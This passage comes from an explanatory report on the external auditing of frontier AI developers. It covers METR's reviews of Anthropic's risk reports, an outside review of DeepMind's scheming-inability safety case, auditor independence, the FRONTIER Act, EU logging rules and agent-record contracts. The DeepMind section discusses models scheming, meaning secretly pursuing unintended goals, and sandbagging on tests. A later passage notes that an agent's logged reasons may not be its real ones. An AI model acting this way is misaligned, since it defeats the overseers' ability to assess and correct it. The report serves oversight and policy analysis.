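Anthropic's internal report contained examples, withheld from the public, that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These examples didn't change the overall conclusion, but they made it depend more on what the models couldn't do. Safety of this kind is temporary because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. METR's agreement about the July models therefore doesn't carry over to their successors.

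METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If an evaluator would usually report low risk even when the risk was high, its agreement adds little to the developer's own report. METR's criticisms are probably more useful than its agreement, because they identify specific weaknesses that Anthropic can fix.

A review based on one company document belongs near the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' scale. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, $P$ can't be above 2 because METR had no enforceable right of access, and $E$ can't be above 1 because Anthropic could have altered anything METR read. The risk report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review would get a 0 for shared systems if the reviewer was one of the models under assessment.

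An evaluator can accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In the May review, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but it changed its mind because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR had much more access in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report had described AI as making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the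 true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, but readers could just as well have taken the public description to mean 1.3.

However, the public could see little of what METR learned from its greater access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure which was right. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on questions where experts might well disagree.

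### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can also review a developer's argument without special access if the developer publishes it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The company argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm this way, which avoids the harder question of whether the model would try to.

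The argument has two premises. To cause severe harm by scheming ($H$), a model needs to be as good at stealth as the best humans ($T$), and it needs situational awareness ($A$), a working knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. The model lacks at least one of these:

$$H \Rightarrow (T \wedge A), \qquad \neg T \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined both in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft.

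The reviewers cite two accidents against the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change went through a trusted route without any stealth, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

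The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Both incidents were accidents, whereas the safety case concerns a model that causes harm deliberately. But a review process that misses a serious fault introduced by mistake could also miss the same fault introduced on purpose. DeepMind supported this premise with a short passage arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging companies. The examples show that the premise needs better evidence.

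The second premise relies on tests. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model didn't reliably show top human-level stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. The reviewers also argue that tests of a model can't justify such a deployment without evidence about the company's processes and organisation.

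The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be too strict for a research paper.

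Somebody willing to look for an exception could find the CrowdStrike example without confidential information. But a reviewer working only from public documents couldn't have found the examples that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. Publishing the argument and giving a few evaluators the confidential evidence would allow both kinds of criticism. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and share it with trusted reviewers where possible.

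### Payment, standards and false reassurance

An auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays has a reason to keep that company happy. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. These rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it while the company still pays the auditor, so they also call for urgent work on other payment models. In one possible model, all developers would pay into a fund and someone else would choose each developer's auditor.

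Independence depends on more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The danger is that the public will wrongly believe somebody is checking Anthropic the way a regulator checks a bank.

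METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, although nobody outside can know what it might otherwise have written. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR has no legal powers over Anthropic like those a banking supervisor has over a bank. It can publish a finding but can't make Anthropic act on it, so it is better described as a source of information than as a check.

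Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. She says companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly to the companies.

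Full publication isn't always possible. Even METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors. That is a good reason to withhold some evidence, but a company can also use it as an excuse to hide an embarrassing finding. An evaluator who has seen the material can say publicly whether the stated reason is genuine.

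Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. This non-profit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could discipline bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. A separate proposal would have governments license verification bodies themselves.

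Such a board could already enforce rules on payment, conflicts of interest and the disclosure of redactions. Cotra's objection applies to its technical standards, because the board couldn't yet specify how much evidence is enough to rule out dangerous misalignment. If it set such a standard too soon, auditors might meet it without learning much about the risk, which is the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues want to avoid. The board could start by requiring auditors to publish their methods and as much evidence as security allows, then add technical standards as the science improves.

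### From a developer to a single contribution

A favourable judgement of a developer can increase our trust in the process behind an agent's work. For example, an evaluator might confirm that the developer keeps complete logs, labels its model versions correctly and investigates alarms. An auditor could then give more weight to a contribution's trace and provenance record.

An outside evaluator's judgement about a company's agent-written changes overall doesn't certify any particular change. Suppose an evaluator correctly establishes that at most one in 10,000 of these changes is dangerous. If the company accepts 50,000 a year, an average of up to five a year could be dangerous, and the evaluator can't identify which.

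An outside evaluator may also have studied a different question from the one at hand. METR assessed the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, not how well those models handle missing dates or whether the membership company protects its backups.

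## Laws and bills that require records or audits

METR could review Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic allowed it. A law can require such reviews and require companies to keep the records auditors need. How much a law helps someone judge agent-written work depends on whether it covers the individual contribution, the agent's records, or only the model's developer.

### The FRONTIER Act

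In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill aims to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or crime (such as theft) committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

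The duties depend on the developer's size, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or started to | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit |
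| Very large | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Have a licensed organisation assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The membership company has not trained such a model, so the bill would place no duties on it. The same is true of nearly every company and open-source project that uses agents.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out two gaps in its coverage. A research company could spend well over $10 billion and still fall outside the top tier because it has no revenue yet. The government could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms may let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

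LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees that day, and it was still in committee in September.

### Compliance and adequacy

The bill provides for two kinds of audit. A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and an adequacy assessment checks whether its safety measures are good enough. If a framework requires staff to examine every alarm about an agent within a week, a developer that takes six days complies, but the framework is inadequate if an agent can do serious damage in an hour. In the notation of the first section, the compliance audit compares what the developer does with its specification $S$, and the adequacy assessment evaluates whether meeting $S$ would achieve what people require, $R$.

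| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| What the report contains | Whether the developer has substantially complied, and any important deviations | Weaknesses in the framework and in practice, and recommended corrections |
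| Who sees it | The public sees a redacted version | The government gets it at the same time as the developer; the public sees a redacted version |

An IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would have to consider the developer's internal use of its models as well as their release. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar requirement.

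Both kinds of auditor would have a right to timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably need. METR had no such right. Developers could impose security measures, such as requiring the compliance auditor to read documents on site. An IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on its access.

After an adequacy report, the developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The bill would require the Commerce Department to specify when corrective action is mandatory, but it does not itself require the developer to adopt the recommendations. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the development or use of the model.

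A developer that breaks the audit rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. The maximum for a full year would be $365 million, or about a fifth of the average annual revenue of a company just over the top threshold. Violating an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

Very large developers must keep each adequacy report and its supporting material for five years, but the list of duties backed by fines omits this one. The omission may be a drafting mistake, because the list includes a subsection that places no duty on developers. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance.

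A right of access to records is useful only if the records exist. The bill doesn't require developers to log what their agents do, although later regulations might. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late unless records are made at the time and verification is truly independent.

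In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that it had not noticed when they happened, according to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). It discovered them months later by going back through its records, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Without those records, an outside auditor would probably have missed them too.

### Competition between private verifiers

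Developers would choose their own independent verification organisations (IVOs). King thinks competition would attract experts from AI companies, insurers and safety institutes, who could update their methods faster than Congress can update a law. Each IVO would build a track record, and the government could revoke the licence of one that did biased or careless work. Freedman and Hadfield add that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the expertise, but that no system yet requires and rewards independent evaluation. They also expect verified reports to help insurers, who have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks.

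Hadfield has a stake in the idea, having proposed "regulatory markets" of this kind in 2023 with Anthropic's Jack Clark. But someone without a stake could reasonably want a specialist with a right of access, rather than the company itself, to do the review.

The main danger is that developers will choose lenient verifiers. King argues that no developer wants an IVO that charges more or is known to be slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a thorough investigation takes time and money, so the same preferences could favour a less thorough IVO.

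Such an IVO would be hard to identify from its track record. Suppose it writes ten reports a year for ten years, and no catastrophe follows. Even if we treat the 100 reports as independent trials, by the rule of three this record is compatible with a catastrophe after as many as 3% of reports. A strict IVO and a lenient one could therefore have the same clean record for a long time. The standard is also loose, because two honest experts could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of disaster.

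Under the bill, the government would license only IVOs that are independent of the AI industry, and could order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the market was working. The bill bans payments that depend on the result of a compliance audit, but leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations.

Lawsuits would do little to discourage leniency. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since few organisations would otherwise risk assessing such models, but this rule also protects an IVO that was merely careless. Much would therefore depend on whether the government could recognise a bad assessment. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the government's own testing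 centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that investment would help.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to automatically record events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, monitor the systems after release and oversee their operation. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires both a system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

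The duty covers AI systems for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and remote biometric identification. It also covers AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some medical devices, if the AI is the product itself or a component that protects health, safety or property.

The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, notes. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

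Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A credit-scoring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without having to meet the logging rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

Acting on its own doesn't make an agent high-risk. The logging duty applies to an agent that a bank uses to decide who is creditworthy, but not to one that the membership company uses to write its deletion function. If a coding agent writes part of a credit-scoring system, Article 12 requires logs of the scoring system in use, which show how it treated applicants but not how the agent wrote or tested the code.

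### The Singapore guidance

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The auditability principle requires that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. This comes closer to requiring the records discussed in the section on traces.

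The report divides the work as follows:

- **Agent developers** build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. They should also give users a way to see what the agent did for them.
- **Deployers**, the organisations that use the agent, adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts.
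- **Whoever runs several agents together** keeps the records coherent across agents and organisations.

The last of these addresses a gap that even complete logs can leave. If the membership company's agent hands part of a job to another company's agent, each company could have a complete log of its own agent and still be unable to show which request led to which action. The operator of the system that connects the agents can give the whole job one identifier and make sure both logs include it.

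Nobody faces a penalty for ignoring any of this guidance. The companion report describes regulators as converging on automatic and tamper-evident logs, but Article 12 of the AI Act requires only that logging be automatic. The guidance also doesn't specify how long to keep the records. Its advice to log reasoning is sensible as long as auditors remember that the reasons an agent writes down may not be its actual ones.

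### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI. Three would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside AI companies. The other two concern limits on how fast AI can improve itself and on the overall pace of development.

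Embedded evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, including the METR staff mentioned in the previous section. It can still withdraw from the arrangement, but a law could prevent that. Amodei notes that a White House accord advocates similar steps across the industry.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. Amodei (2026) had acknowledged in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led to such accusations.

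Dave Karpf, another critic, agrees with Amodei that competition is pushing companies to take risks, but asks who should set the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

The suspicion of self-interest is strongest for limits on the pace of development, which could protect the company in the lead. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for a duty to host evaluators if the duty applies only to the largest developers, because Anthropic would bear the cost and small rivals would not. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day could still lose their independence by coming to share the staff's view of the risks. The law would therefore have to specify who appoints and pays the evaluators and what they may publish.

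### What each rule reaches

None of these rules would require anyone to check a particular contribution just because an agent made it:

| Rule | Status | Individual contribution | Agent's records | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | No | Only as evidence for the auditor | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Bill | No | Only as evidence for the IVO | Yes, if very large |
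| EU logging duty | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Yes, if the agent is a high-risk system | Yes, as provider of such a system |
| Singapore auditability principle | Guidance | No | Yes, for any agent | Asks it to build the logging |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Proposal | No | Evaluators might see them | Yes |

A contribution can still be regulated as part of the product that contains it. Code in a medical device has to meet the rules for medical devices, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. These rules apply to the finished product, so the manufacturer has to decide how closely to check each change.

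It makes sense for catastrophic-risk laws to concentrate on developers, because there are few of them and their models do work for millions of others. A government inspector couldn't examine 110 million pull requests a month. But anyone deciding whether to merge one of those pull requests has to rely on checks that these laws don't provide.

### Contracts, project policies and liability

Companies can use contracts with their suppliers to require most of what the laws omit. The sports clubs that buy the membership program could require the seller to provide a provenance record, have a named person approve each agent-written change, and let the clubs' auditor read the traces. The seller may need a similar contract with the company that runs its agent to get the records it must hand over.

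A contract should also set how long the records are kept. If the seller copies the EU's six-month minimum, the trace of a change may be gone before the fault it caused appears. For example, an agent might introduce a fault in January that affects annual members only when their memberships expire, which for someone who joined that month is a year later. Keeping the traces for two years would avoid this, but it would also mean holding more personal data for longer.

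Open-source maintainers usually have no such contract with the strangers who send them patches. They can make rules for their projects, like the Linux kernel's requirement that a human review AI-generated code and take responsibility for it. Maintainers can refuse a patch that breaks the rules, but they can't make a contributor keep or hand over the agent's trace.

If an agent's work causes harm, a court may have to decide who pays. The FRONTIER Act would leave general laws in place but stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois among the Act's targets. States could still regulate companies that use AI, for example by requiring them to keep traces of what their agents do, provided that the rule placed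 no new duties on the model's developer.

Liability gives companies a reason to check contributions that no regulator will see. It also gives them mixed reasons to keep records, because a trace could show a court either careful testing or an ignored warning. Companies that can choose may therefore keep fewer records than an auditor would need, and a legal duty to keep traces would remove that choice. Even with good records, a court can usually compensate the clubs for lost membership data but not recover it.
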